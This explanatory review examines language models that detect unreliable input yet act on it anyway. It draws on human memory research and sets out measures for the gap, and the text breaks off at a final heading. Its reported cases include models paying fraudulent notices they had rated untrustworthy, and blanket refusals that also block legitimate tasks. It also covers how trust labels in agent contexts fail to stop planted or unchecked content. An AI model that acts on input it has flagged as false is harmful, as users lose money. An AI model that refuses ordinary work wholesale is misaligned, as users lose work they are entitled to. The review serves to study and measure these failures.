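# When language models detect unreliable input but fail to act on the detection

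## Detecting a problem and acting on it are two different things

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies use these models to answer questions from documents and, as agents, to carry out tasks such as buying things or filing forms. Much of the text they work from comes from outside sources, and some of it is unreliable because it is false, unsupported, contradictory, or planted to mislead. A model can fail to detect the problem, or it can detect it and go ahead anyway, for example by calling a document untrustworthy and then answering as if it were sound. Detection that has little or no effect on the answer or action is called a monitoring-control gap, a term that borrows "monitoring" and "control" from the psychology of memory.

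In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each model a false notice, such as a demand for a fee, and had it score the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked for the payment, which the model could make with a simulated payment tool. Four of the five models acted on between 34% and 99% of the payment and credential notices they had scored 3 or lower. The fifth, Gemini-3.6-Flash, acted on none. The low score was still in the conversation when the model acted, so the model had not lost the information.

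Some models spend money more carefully. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents authorized to spend money, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of 80 payment tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of the adversarial tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed two.

### What a model reads

A language model keeps nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier turns with each new question. Everything the model receives in one call is its context, and the context window is the limit on its length. In the payment case, the notice, the model's own score and the user's request all arrived as parts of one long text.

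Documents enter the context through retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question in a database or on the web and pastes them in next to it. Tool results enter in a similar way. The model writes a short structured command, such as the name of a payment function with an amount and a recipient, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and puts the result into the context. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives the example of an agent that guesses a customer is on the enterprise plan and writes the guess into its memory store. Four days later, a new session looks the customer up and gets the guess back with a record number and a timestamp, which make it look like a fact although nobody has checked it.

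Ordinary computers guard against confusing instructions with data by keeping program code in memory that nothing can write to, and incoming data in memory that the processor will not run. A context window typically mixes the two, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. Developers label the parts of a context and train models to respect the labels. One such scheme, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls "trust layers", ranks the operator's instructions above the user's and puts tool output at the bottom. But the labels are input to the same computation as the text they label, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering that creates no hard boundary. This is because the standard transformer, the design behind most current models, passes trusted and untrusted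 text through a common pipeline with no fixed barrier based on where the text came from, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). A designer could build such a barrier, for example by giving untrusted text a separate encoder or by blocking it from the parts of the computation that control behavior.

Most of this security literature concerns commands that an attacker hides in a document, but unreliable input also includes incorrect data that contains no command, such as a wrong account balance. A model that ignored every instruction in its documents would still have to judge whether the balance was correct.

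Bronder's experiment with Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of how much a label can affect a model's behavior. The model had to name an item's color code or abstain, and its only evidence was a record from a tool. When the record was wrong, the model repeated the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials without a label and in 15 of 24 when a wrapper marked the record "unchecked". When the record was correct, the model gave the code in 11 of 12 trials without the label and 3 of 12 with it. Since the model couldn't tell correct records from wrong ones, it is fairer to pool the trials. The model then relied on the record in 25 of 36 trials without the label and 18 of 36 with it. The label may have made the model somewhat more cautious, but the model still relied on an unchecked record half the time. The samples are small, and the wrapper also changed several other things about the record.

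### Monitoring and control

The terms for separating detection from action come from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which examines how people judge and manage their own memories. It divides cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list or searching memory for a name, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information about the task's progress up to the meta level. Control runs from the meta level down to the object level and starts, continues or stops an action. Koriat (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, fills gaps by inference and memorizes while monitoring and adjusting these activities.

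In Nelson and Narens's account, a student sets a standard of mastery, judges how well they have learned each item, and stops studying an item when the judgment reaches the standard. Control therefore requires a threshold as well as a judgment. This threshold, called the response criterion, can change independently. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana changed how readily people gave an answer that came to mind but did not change their chance of recalling the correct answer.

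Nelson and Narens argued that monitoring and control are logically independent, because controlling a process doesn't by itself provide any information about it. Oh and Gobet (2025) apply this scheme to language models in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. They observe that the common method of generating an answer and then verifying it leaves out any monitoring before the model commits to an answer. They propose a framework but report no experiments. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on metacognitive abilities in language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of these abilities.

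Applying the terms "monitoring" and "control" to a language model stretches their original meaning. Nelson and Narens wrote about people who judge their own memory, whereas a model that scores a payment notice judges material from outside. A standard transformer also has no separate part designed as a meta level; the same network writes the score and makes the payment. When applied to a model, the terms therefore refer to two functions without specifying what carries them out.

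A model can detect a problem without acting on it, or act without detecting one, so there are four possible outcomes. They are easiest to see when a model handles a false notice and a genuine one side by side.

| Outcome | How it rates the two notices | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without control | False one lower | Pays both |
| Control without monitoring | Both alike | Refuses both |
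| Monitoring and control, coupled | False one lower | Pays the genuine one, refuses or checks the false one |
| Neither | Both alike | Pays both |

Nelson and Narens compared monitoring without control to a spy, or to a time traveller who may watch history but not change it. The opposite case, control without monitoring, is easy to mistake for good judgment. In an early version of their study, Kanaan and colleagues found test items on which no model did any harm, because the models refused to transmit card, account or identification numbers under any condition. They concluded that these items measured a guardrail around credentials, not resistance to the false claim. Such blanket caution lowers harm without coupling, that is, without the action depending on what the model detected. The test has to include the genuine notice because a single refusal doesn't show whether the model acted on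 something it detected or would have refused anyway.

### Failures that look similar

The most common alternative explanation for a bad action is that the model did not notice the problem. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine. Only a separate measure of detection could show whether Sonnet overlooked the earlier purchase or noticed it and paid anyway. Sometimes there is also little to detect. For example, some of Kanaan and colleagues' notices gave false schedules or locations that no reader could have checked from the conversation.

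A model might also fail to act because it is unable to. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model writes out a correct algorithm but makes mistakes following its steps. Declining a payment doesn't require the accurate bookkeeping that makes following an algorithm hard for language models.

Failing to act on a detected problem also differs from lying. A liar says something they believe is false in order to mislead someone. The model in the payment case stated its doubt openly and then acted against it. The behavior looks more like lying when a model answers confidently while its internal activity indicates that the premise is false. Even then, the activity shows only that the information is present in the model, and establishing an intention to deceive would require separate evidence.

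Social pressure is harder to rule out as an explanation. Models tend to give way when a user insists, and a request is already a mild form of insistence, although the user in the payment case never argued that the notice was genuine. Kanaan and colleagues tested how much the request contributed. In one condition, the user only forwarded the notice with the necessary details and let the model decide how to handle it. Harmful actions on notices that the models had rated untrustworthy fell from 67% to 27%. Compliance with the request thus accounts for a good part of the effect, but not for the remaining 27%. Some of the drop also reflects a general reluctance to act, because the models carried out fewer of the legitimate tasks too.

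### What counts as detection

Studies of the gap use "detects" in three senses. A model's output may identify a problem when a researcher asks, as with the credibility score. The output may also identify a problem unprompted, in a warning to the user or a remark in the written reasoning. Or the model's internal activity may contain a signal that a researcher can read, whether or not the output mentions the problem.

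A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it. In symbols, hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l and Fₗ is what that layer computes. Because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, information from an early layer can persist through many later ones. The last hidden state determines the model's prediction of the next piece of text. Researchers call these numbers activations and can record them while the model runs if they have access to its weights.

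A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those recordings. The researcher collects hidden states from many statements, labels each statement true or false, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the hidden states contain information about truth, or about something that went along with truth in the examples. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the model. They also caution that a model may carry information it never uses, which they call the causal gap. A successful probe is therefore at most evidence of monitoring.

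Steering tests whether a model's behavior depends on a signal in its activations. The researcher takes a direction v in activation space, often one that a probe has found, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state during a run, so that hₗ becomes hₗ + αv. If adding the direction for "this is false" makes the model stop and check, then the model's behavior can depend on that direction. It may not do so in ordinary use, because a large α can push the activations into states that no normal text produces. A related method, activation patching, copies an activation from a successful run into a failed one and measures how much of the correct answer's probability this restores. Both methods require access to the model's weights, which is one reason most such evidence comes from small models.

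A model can detect a problem in one of the three senses but not the others. Asking a model about a problem can also change what it does. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the credibility question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A model that flags a notice when asked might never have mentioned it unprompted. A model that says nothing may still have the internal signal, and a written doubt may be a stock phrase that reflects little of what the model computed. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds with the same caution, regarding people as imperfect measuring devices and studying the distortions in what they reported.

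More doubt does not always mean better detection, either. When Kanaan and colleagues put an unrelated message before the items that Gemma-2-27B-IT had to rate, the model's scores fell by 0.19 points for misleading items and 0.30 for genuine ones, so it rated both as less trustworthy but was slightly worse at telling them apart.

How much a harmful action proves also depends on what is meant by detection. If the model has written down a low score, the score is in its context when it acts, and all its later computation can use it. But a signal that only a probe can find may be in a layer or at a position that doesn't affect the choice of action.

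## What human experiments show about monitoring without control

A person who gives a wrong answer, like a model that pays a false notice, may have missed the problem or had doubts and gone ahead anyway. Long before anyone tested language models for this, memory psychologists found ways to measure a person's doubt separately from what the person does about it. In their experiments, healthy adults mostly act on doubts about their own memory. Exceptions occur in some patients, in some kinds of decision, and with information from an unreliable source.

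### Volunteering and withholding answers

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) began *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* by distinguishing how much of an event a person correctly reports, which they call quantity, from how much of the report is true, which they call accuracy. If five people were present at an event and a witness names three of them, quantity is 60% and accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, quantity stays at 60% but accuracy falls to 75%. The two measures are equal on a test where people must answer every question. They can differ when people may say "I don't know", because the scores then depend on which answers people withhold.

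In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person retrieves the best answer they can find and estimates the probability that it is right. They give the answer only if this estimate reaches their response criterion, which they set according to what is at stake. The result can be bad because the estimates don't separate right answers from wrong ones (poor monitoring), because the person's choices don't follow the estimates (low control sensitivity), or because the criterion is too low or too high for the situation.

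To measure these separately, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, the students had to answer everything, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was correct. In the second round, they could skip any question without penalty. One group won one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each error, counted over a random sample of 15 questions. The other group also won one shekel for each correct answer but lost ten for each error. Some students had to produce the answers themselves (recall), and others chose from five options (recognition). Only 1.1% of the answers changed between rounds, so the first-round ratings could be used to measure the students' confidence in the answers they later gave or withheld.

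The main statistic in this research is the gamma correlation. To measure monitoring, the researcher takes every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person. C is the number of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence, and D is the number in which it had the lower. Ties don't count. Then

γ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Someone with four correct and five incorrect answers has 20 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If the correct answer had higher confidence in 15 pairs and lower confidence in 3, with 2 ties, gamma is (15 − 3)/(15 + 3), or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the correct answer had higher confidence in every untied pair, and a value near 0 means confidence was no guide to correctness. To measure control sensitivity, the researcher makes the same calculation with volunteered and withheld answers in place of correct and incorrect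 ones.

Gamma uses only the order of the ratings. A person who gives every wrong answer a 40% chance of being right and every right answer a 41% chance gets a perfect monitoring score, although the percentages are badly off. Someone who answers only when 95% sure and someone who answers whenever at least 20% sure can both have a control gamma of 1, so the criterion has to be estimated separately. Koriat and Goldsmith tried each confidence level a student had used as a cutoff and kept the one that correctly sorted the most answers into volunteered and withheld. Control gamma is also undefined for a person who volunteers every answer, since there are no withheld answers to compare.

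The students' decisions to volunteer an answer followed their confidence in it very closely. Gamma between confidence and volunteering averaged 0.97 for recall and 0.93 for recognition, and a simple confidence cutoff accounted for 92% of all decisions. Confidence tracked correctness less closely, with a gamma of 0.87 for recall and 0.68 for recognition, where students could guess correctly without knowing the answer. The students thus relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, and Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that they had no better basis for deciding.

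Students' answers were much more accurate when they could skip questions. In the recall test, 47% of the forced answers were correct. When students could skip, 76% of the answers they gave were correct under the small penalty and 88% under the large one. But they also withheld some correct answers.

The payoffs also imply a best criterion. If a correct answer wins G and an error loses L, giving an answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is zero or more when p is at least L/(G + L), so the best criterion is 0.50 for the small penalty and 0.91 for the large one. The students' estimated criteria averaged 0.61 and 0.84, so they were more cautious when the penalty was larger, but the difference was smaller than the one between the best criteria.

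### When confidence is wrong

Raising the criterion improves accuracy only to the extent that the person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith showed this with simulations, and a simplified case can be worked out by hand. If a person's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the answers they hold with 70% confidence are correct, then a criterion of c gives an accuracy of (1 + c)/2 and a quantity of (1 − c²)/2. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 increases accuracy from 50% to 75% and reduces quantity from 50% to 37.5%. Raising it to 0.9 increases accuracy to 95%, but the person gives correct answers to fewer than 10% of the questions. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay at 50% whatever the criterion, and raising it would only reduce the number of correct answers.

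Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment came close to this last case. They gave 30 students a recall test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, for which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, many people confidently say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Measure | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
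| Gamma, confidence and volunteering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated response criterion | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy when free to skip | 75.0% | 21.0% |

On the deceptive questions, the students kept acting on their confidence even though it barely predicted whether they were right. Their accuracy was 21%, far below the 50% they needed to break even. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a set of ordinary and very difficult questions on which the score was just as low when students had to answer everything, at 11.2%. On that set, letting students skip questions raised accuracy to 63.0%. The poor result on the deceptive questions therefore came from bad monitoring, not just from a lack of knowledge.

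The students had few doubts, and they acted on the ones they had. This is the opposite of a monitoring-control gap, but someone who saw only their wrong answers might have concluded that they were ignoring their doubts.

The coupling between monitoring and control in these experiments is probably close to the strongest we can expect. Both the students' ratings and their decisions to answer concerned whether the answer was right. Skipping carried no penalty, the instructions mentioned it, and nobody was pressing for an answer. In earlier experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith, participants lost all their winnings if they made a single error, and a quarter of them gave no wrong answers. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) later placed this work within a view of remembering as something people do for a purpose, on a particular occasion. People have other reasons to speak on other occasions, and control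 sensitivity could be lower then. The method needs only answers, ratings and choices, and Cacioli (2026) adapted it to 20 language models in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*.

### From judgment to choice

A high gamma correlation between confidence and volunteering an answer doesn't prove that confidence causes the choice. Something else, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind, might cause both. To test for causation, a researcher has to change confidence without changing the underlying memory.

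Metcalfe and Finn (2008) tested whether judgments of learning affect what people choose to study, in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*. A judgment of learning is a person's prediction of how likely they are to recall something later. Participants studied some word pairs three times in a first session and once in a second, and other pairs once and then three times. By the end they remembered both kinds equally well, but they gave higher judgments to the pairs they had seen more often in the first session. When they chose what to study again, they followed these mistaken judgments. In another experiment, participants made their judgments after a delay, and both the illusion and the bias in their choices disappeared. The judgments are the most likely cause of the bias, since memory was the same for both kinds of pair and so can't explain it.

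The link between monitoring and control is weaker when a choice involves more than whether something is known. In *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (Schulz, Bröder and colleagues, 2026), 55 students studied 60 words and picked about half of them to see again. The words were either concrete or abstract and either emotional or neutral, and people usually expect to remember concrete and emotional words better. Both properties affected the students' choices. A second experiment varied the font and how common the words were. One group made choices and a separate group made judgments of learning. Only one of the two properties had a reliable average effect on choices, and across the paper the effects on choices were smaller than those on judgments.

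Schulz and colleagues point out that choosing to restudy a word takes effort, while judging how likely you are to recall it commits you to nothing. Someone may think they will probably forget 40 of 60 words and still not want to study 40 words again, or they may underestimate how much restudying would help. In either case, they have noticed the problem and have a reason not to act on it. Their choices may therefore be only weakly linked to their judgments because of their goals, even if nothing is wrong with how they use those judgments.

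Averages can also hide coupling. In the second experiment, most participants did use both properties, but some picked the words that people tend to judge hard to remember, while others picked the ones that people tend to judge easy. Averaging over these opposite policies cancelled out part of the effect. Either policy can make sense, since a learner with plenty of time may work on the hardest material, while one who can't learn everything may do better with items just within reach.

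Schulz and colleagues used separate groups because asking for a judgment can change the choice that follows. People who have just rated a word as poorly learned may feel bound to restudy it. In *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, learners who made such judgments chose more items for restudy. They may only have changed their criterion for restudying, without getting better at picking the items that needed work. In *Learners Ability to Decide What Not to Study* (2017), learners who rated their confidence in an earlier attempt at recall then made more accurate restudy decisions. But *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* cites a study by Mitchum and colleagues in which learners who gave judgments matched their study time less closely to the difficulty of the material. A researcher who asks for a judgment and then watches the choice is therefore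 measuring the link between the two under unusual conditions. Kanaan and colleagues found, for example, that harmful payments increased when they left out their credibility question.

Even a choice that follows from good monitoring may achieve little. In *Allocation of Self-Paced Study Time and the "Labor-in-Vain Effect"*, Nelson and Leonesio (1988) told some learners to aim for speed and others for accuracy. The accuracy group spent up to 10 seconds longer on each item and gave most of the extra time to the difficult ones, as one would expect of people who had noticed what they didn't know, but they recalled hardly any more. The data were correlational, so they don't show whether the time would have done more good elsewhere. But in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, Tullis and Benjamin (2011) found that learners who set their own pace through a list of words later recognized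 more of them than learners who had no control, even when both groups spent the same total time. Nelson and Leonesio's result is a reason to score whether someone acts on a detected problem separately from whether the action fixes it.

### Patients and older adults

If monitoring and control are separate functions, illness or age might damage one and spare the other. Danion and colleagues (2001) looked for this in *Defective relationship between subjective experience and behavior in schizophrenia*, using Koriat and Goldsmith's method to give 18 patients with schizophrenia and 18 healthy people a general-knowledge task with two levels of incentive. The patients' confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, and their decisions to answer or withhold an answer followed their confidence less closely. Yet they adjusted how much confidence they required before answering to the incentives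 about as much as the healthy group did.

The patients' lower control sensitivity is what a monitoring-control gap would look like in a person, but their monitoring was also worse, and the two deficits may be connected. In this method, patients rate their confidence first and make their choice later. If their confidence changed in between, the choice would fit the earlier rating poorly even if they were acting on what they felt at that moment. Koriat and Goldsmith speculated that the same thing might explain why their healthy students' choices followed confidence a little less closely on deceptive questions. The patients still responded normally to incentives, which shows that they understood the payoffs and could become more or less cautious.

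Bacon, Izaute and Danion (2007), in *Preserved memory monitoring but impaired memory control during episodic encoding*, report a clearer separation between monitoring and control. Patients with schizophrenia and healthy people learned items that appeared different numbers of times, made judgments of learning, and chose how long to study each item. The patients gave lower judgments overall and remembered less, but their judgments rose appropriately with repetition and predicted later recall as well as the healthy group's did. Their study times, however, did not follow the number of repetitions in the normal way. None of the patients reported using an effective strategy for memorizing the items, so they may have noticed what they hadn't learned without knowing what to do about it. That would also be monitoring without control, but it would call for a different remedy.

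Differences in memory make it difficult to compare monitoring between groups. When people are close to guessing, their confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because there is little difference between them to detect. Across schizophrenia research, much of the apparent deficit in monitoring comes from studies that did not match the groups on task performance, and it is unclear whether a deficit remains when they are matched. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about research on older people.

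Memory declines with age, but the early studies that Pournaghdali and colleagues review mostly found that older adults could predict which items they would recall about as well as younger adults could. Someone who expects to forget a doctor's advice can ask for it in writing, but the prediction helps only if the person does ask. The review covers how accurate such predictions are, not how people use them. Dunlosky and Connor (1997), in *Age Differences in the Allocation of Study Time Account for Age Differences in Memory Performance*, found that both age groups spent more time on material they hadn't yet learned, but that the difference was smaller for older adults. This suggests that older adults' monitoring still guided their study, but less strongly than it did for younger adults.

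### When the unreliable information comes from outside

These experiments all concern people's doubts about their own memory, but a model given a false document is more like a person who has read or heard something untrue. Such information can damage monitoring itself, leaving the person with no doubt to act on. Koriat and Goldsmith cite research in which misleading information after an event led witnesses to report, with high confidence, that they had seen three perpetrators when there had been two.

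In other experiments, people know that information is false because they have been told so. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction said that the closet had been empty. Most participants could recall the correction, but many still drew on the paint and gas when answering questions such as why there was so much smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled results from more than 6,500 people in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* and found that, on average, false information still had a small influence after it was corrected.

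This looks like monitoring without control, since the participants had registered the correction and could repeat it. But they may have remembered the correction without believing it, and a reader who suspects that the first report was right is acting on their own judgment when they mention the paint. Johnson and Seifert also found that participants relied less on the retracted cause when the messages supplied a different one. This suggests a further explanation. People seem to go back to the discredited cause because a bare correction leaves the fire unexplained. Telling someone that a fact is false may be less effective than giving them something else to reason from.

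The Moses illusion mostly reflects a failure to notice an error, though it is easy to confuse with this effect. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew that the Ark was Noah's.

But an answer of "two" is ambiguous, because someone might spot the mistake, assume the questioner meant Noah, and answer helpfully. In *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, Reder and Kusbit (1991) addressed this by telling some people to answer distorted questions as if the names were right and others to point out the distortion. Those told to point out distortions still missed many of them, and they took longer than those told to answer as if the names were right. If people normally noticed the error and chose to overlook it, the instruction to report errors should have removed most of the illusion.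 More likely, they match a question only loosely against what they know, and "Moses" is close enough to "Noah" to go unnoticed.

False statements that slip through in this way can also affect later answers. In *Creating Illusions of Knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) first tested participants' general knowledge. Two weeks later, the participants read stories that contained errors, such as a statement that Franklin invented the light bulb, and then took another general-knowledge test. They repeated some of these errors when answering questions they had got right two weeks before, including ones they had answered with the highest confidence. Psychologists call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect".

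The first test shows that these participants had the knowledge to catch the errors, not that they caught them while reading. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried to make readers more watchful. A general warning that the stories might contain errors did not help, and neither did simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention to spare. Readers later repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated some. This repeated prompt helped where the warning had not, which suggests that much of the problem was that readers weren't checking. They may have missed the remaining errors, or noticed them and still given them as answers later. Finding out which happened would require comparing the specific errors each reader flagged with that reader's later answers, not just counting the errors repeated.

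## How monitoring and control can be measured separately in a model

Language models make it easier to compare what a reader flags with what that reader does later. A researcher can give the same model hundreds of documents and record which ones it flags as doubtful and which ones it treats as sound when it answers or carries out a task. The flag can be a low rating, a written warning or the output of a probe.

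### Four measures

The researcher needs sound documents as well as unreliable ones, because a model that flags everything catches every unreliable document without having detected anything. Monitoring therefore takes two rates. The detection rate is the share of unreliable documents that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that it flags. Signal detection theory combines them into one number,

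d′ = Z(detection rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that flags 80% of unreliable documents and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.7. If it flags both kinds equally often, its d′ is 0.

To measure coupling, the researcher looks only at the unreliable documents and compares how often the model acts on the ones it flagged with how often it acts on the ones it missed:

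difference = P(acts | flagged) − P(acts | not flagged).

A difference of 0 means the model behaves the same whether or not it flags a document. A difference of −1 means it acts on every document it misses and none that it flags.

Researchers can also compute gamma, the correlation from the human experiments, for a model. They pair each document the model declined to act on with each one it acted on. C is the number of pairs in which the model had flagged only the document it declined to act on, D is the number in which it had flagged only the document it acted on, and gamma is again (C − D)/(C + D).

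The last measure is how often the model acts on sound documents, which shows what its caution costs.

Suppose three models each flag 80 of 100 unreliable documents and 20 of 100 sound ones. Suppose also that how each model treats a document depends only on whether the model flagged it.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on flagged unreliable documents | 60 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
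| Acts on unflagged unreliable documents | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Gamma | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Acts on unreliable documents in total | 75 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Acts on sound documents | 75 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Model B declined 60 flagged documents and 2 unflagged ones, and did not decline the other 20 flagged and 18 unflagged documents. C is therefore 60 × 18 = 1,080, D is 2 × 20 = 40, and gamma is 1,040/1,120, or 0.93. All three models detect equally well, but only Model B treats flagged documents differently from unflagged ones. Model A has a monitoring-control gap.

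Model C would rank first on a benchmark that counted only harmful actions, but it is cautious with sound and unreliable documents alike. Its difference of 0 suggests a problem, but the results on unreliable documents alone can't rule out that it declines them because it recognizes them by some sign not reflected in its flags. If it did, it would still act on sound documents, and it acts on only 5 of those.

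### Lax criteria and noisy detectors

A model can act on most of the documents it flags and still follow its own judgment closely. Suppose a model rates each document's trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the researcher counts a rating of 3 or less as a flag. The model declines only documents it rated 1. If 20 of the 80 flagged documents got a 1, the model acts on the other 60, the same number as Model A. It also acts on all 20 unflagged documents, so its difference is −0.25. Its gamma is 1 because it had flagged every document it declined. This model has a lax response criterion. Telling it to be stricter could prevent much of the harm, whereas a stricter Model A would decline unflagged documents as readily as flagged ones.

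If the criterion is so lax that the model never declines, gamma is undefined and the difference is 0, as it would be without coupling. The researcher then has to get the model to decline something, for example by raising the stakes with penalties for wrong answers, as Koriat and Goldsmith did. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a report on models that could hand questions to a teammate, likewise warns that a model with a badly placed threshold may still be able to use its confidence.

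Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, estimated the criterion separately. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options each and took each model's confidence from the probability it gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain, and fitted a curve,

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence),

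with a further term for the question's difficulty. The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The criterion is the confidence at which the curve crosses 50%, and the slope β₁ shows how strongly abstaining depends on confidence. GPT-4o's criterion was about 77%, and an extra 10 points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

In another phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Under the first wording, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect on its choices. Under a paraphrase of the same instruction, it abstained on every question at the highest threshold, and its confidence predicted when it abstained. A researcher who had tried only the first wording could have concluded that the model didn't use its confidence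 to decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions. Its low abstention rate may have come from a lax criterion for answering or from a lack of coupling between its confidence and its decision to abstain.

Random errors in measuring detection also make coupling look weaker than it is. If a model doubts 80 of 100 unreliable documents, declines to use those 80 and acts on the other 20, its coupling is perfect. But if a measure of doubt, such as a rating or a probe, is right about each document only 75% of the time, it will flag 60 of the doubted documents and 5 of the others. The model then acts on 5 of the 65 flagged documents and 15 of the 35 unflagged ones, which gives a difference of −0.35 instead of −1 and a gamma of 0.80 instead of 1.

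### Why correlation is not enough

In a model, as in a person, doubt and behavior can occur together because something else causes both. For example, a document full of urgent demands might make Model B write a warning and, separately, trigger a trained habit of refusing such demands. To test whether detection affects behavior, a researcher therefore has to change only the detection.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, measured monitoring through written confidence. Four small open models solved math problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each solution. The solvers' average confidence at that step was between 95% and 99.9%, so they had hardly noticed their errors. Theron also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has lower confidence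 than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. When he compared only steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.56.

Theron then cut solutions off just after a wrong step or a sound one, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in the right answer.

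| Model | Wrong step, "95%" | Wrong step, "10%" | Sound step, "95%" | Sound step, "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Only the numbers in the confidence tags differed, so they must have caused the change. The models could act on written doubt, but they almost never wrote any when they made a mistake. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on criteria for evaluating agents, argues that models have informative signals about their reliability and that the remaining problem is control. In Theron's math problems, though, monitoring was weaker than control. The experiment doesn't show that doubt the model held internally but didn't write down would have had the same effect.

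The low number also reduced right answers after sound steps, so acting on doubt helps only if the doubt is accurate enough. Suppose a separate monitor inserts the low number whenever it flags an error, and a share π of its flags are correct. If the low number raises the rate of right answers by a percentage points after wrong steps and lowers it by b points after sound ones, the average effect is πa − (1 − π)b. This is positive when π is greater than b/(a + b). For Llama, a was 10.2 and b was 13.0, so more than 56% of the monitor's flags would have to be correct. When Theron also told Llama to recheck its work whenever its rating fell below 50%, the low number led to more corrections (32.5%), but only 53.4% of the continuations from sound steps still ended in the right answer.

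Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations with a steering vector built from questions on which the model had either strongly or weakly preferred its chosen answer to abstaining. Adding the vector in one direction or the other moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. This split is not entirely clear, because both the vector and the measure of confidence include the probability the model gives to abstaining, which is close to being the outcome itself. The vector may partly have pushed the model toward abstaining directly, instead of lowering its confidence in its answer.

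### Tests of what models do about their own mistakes

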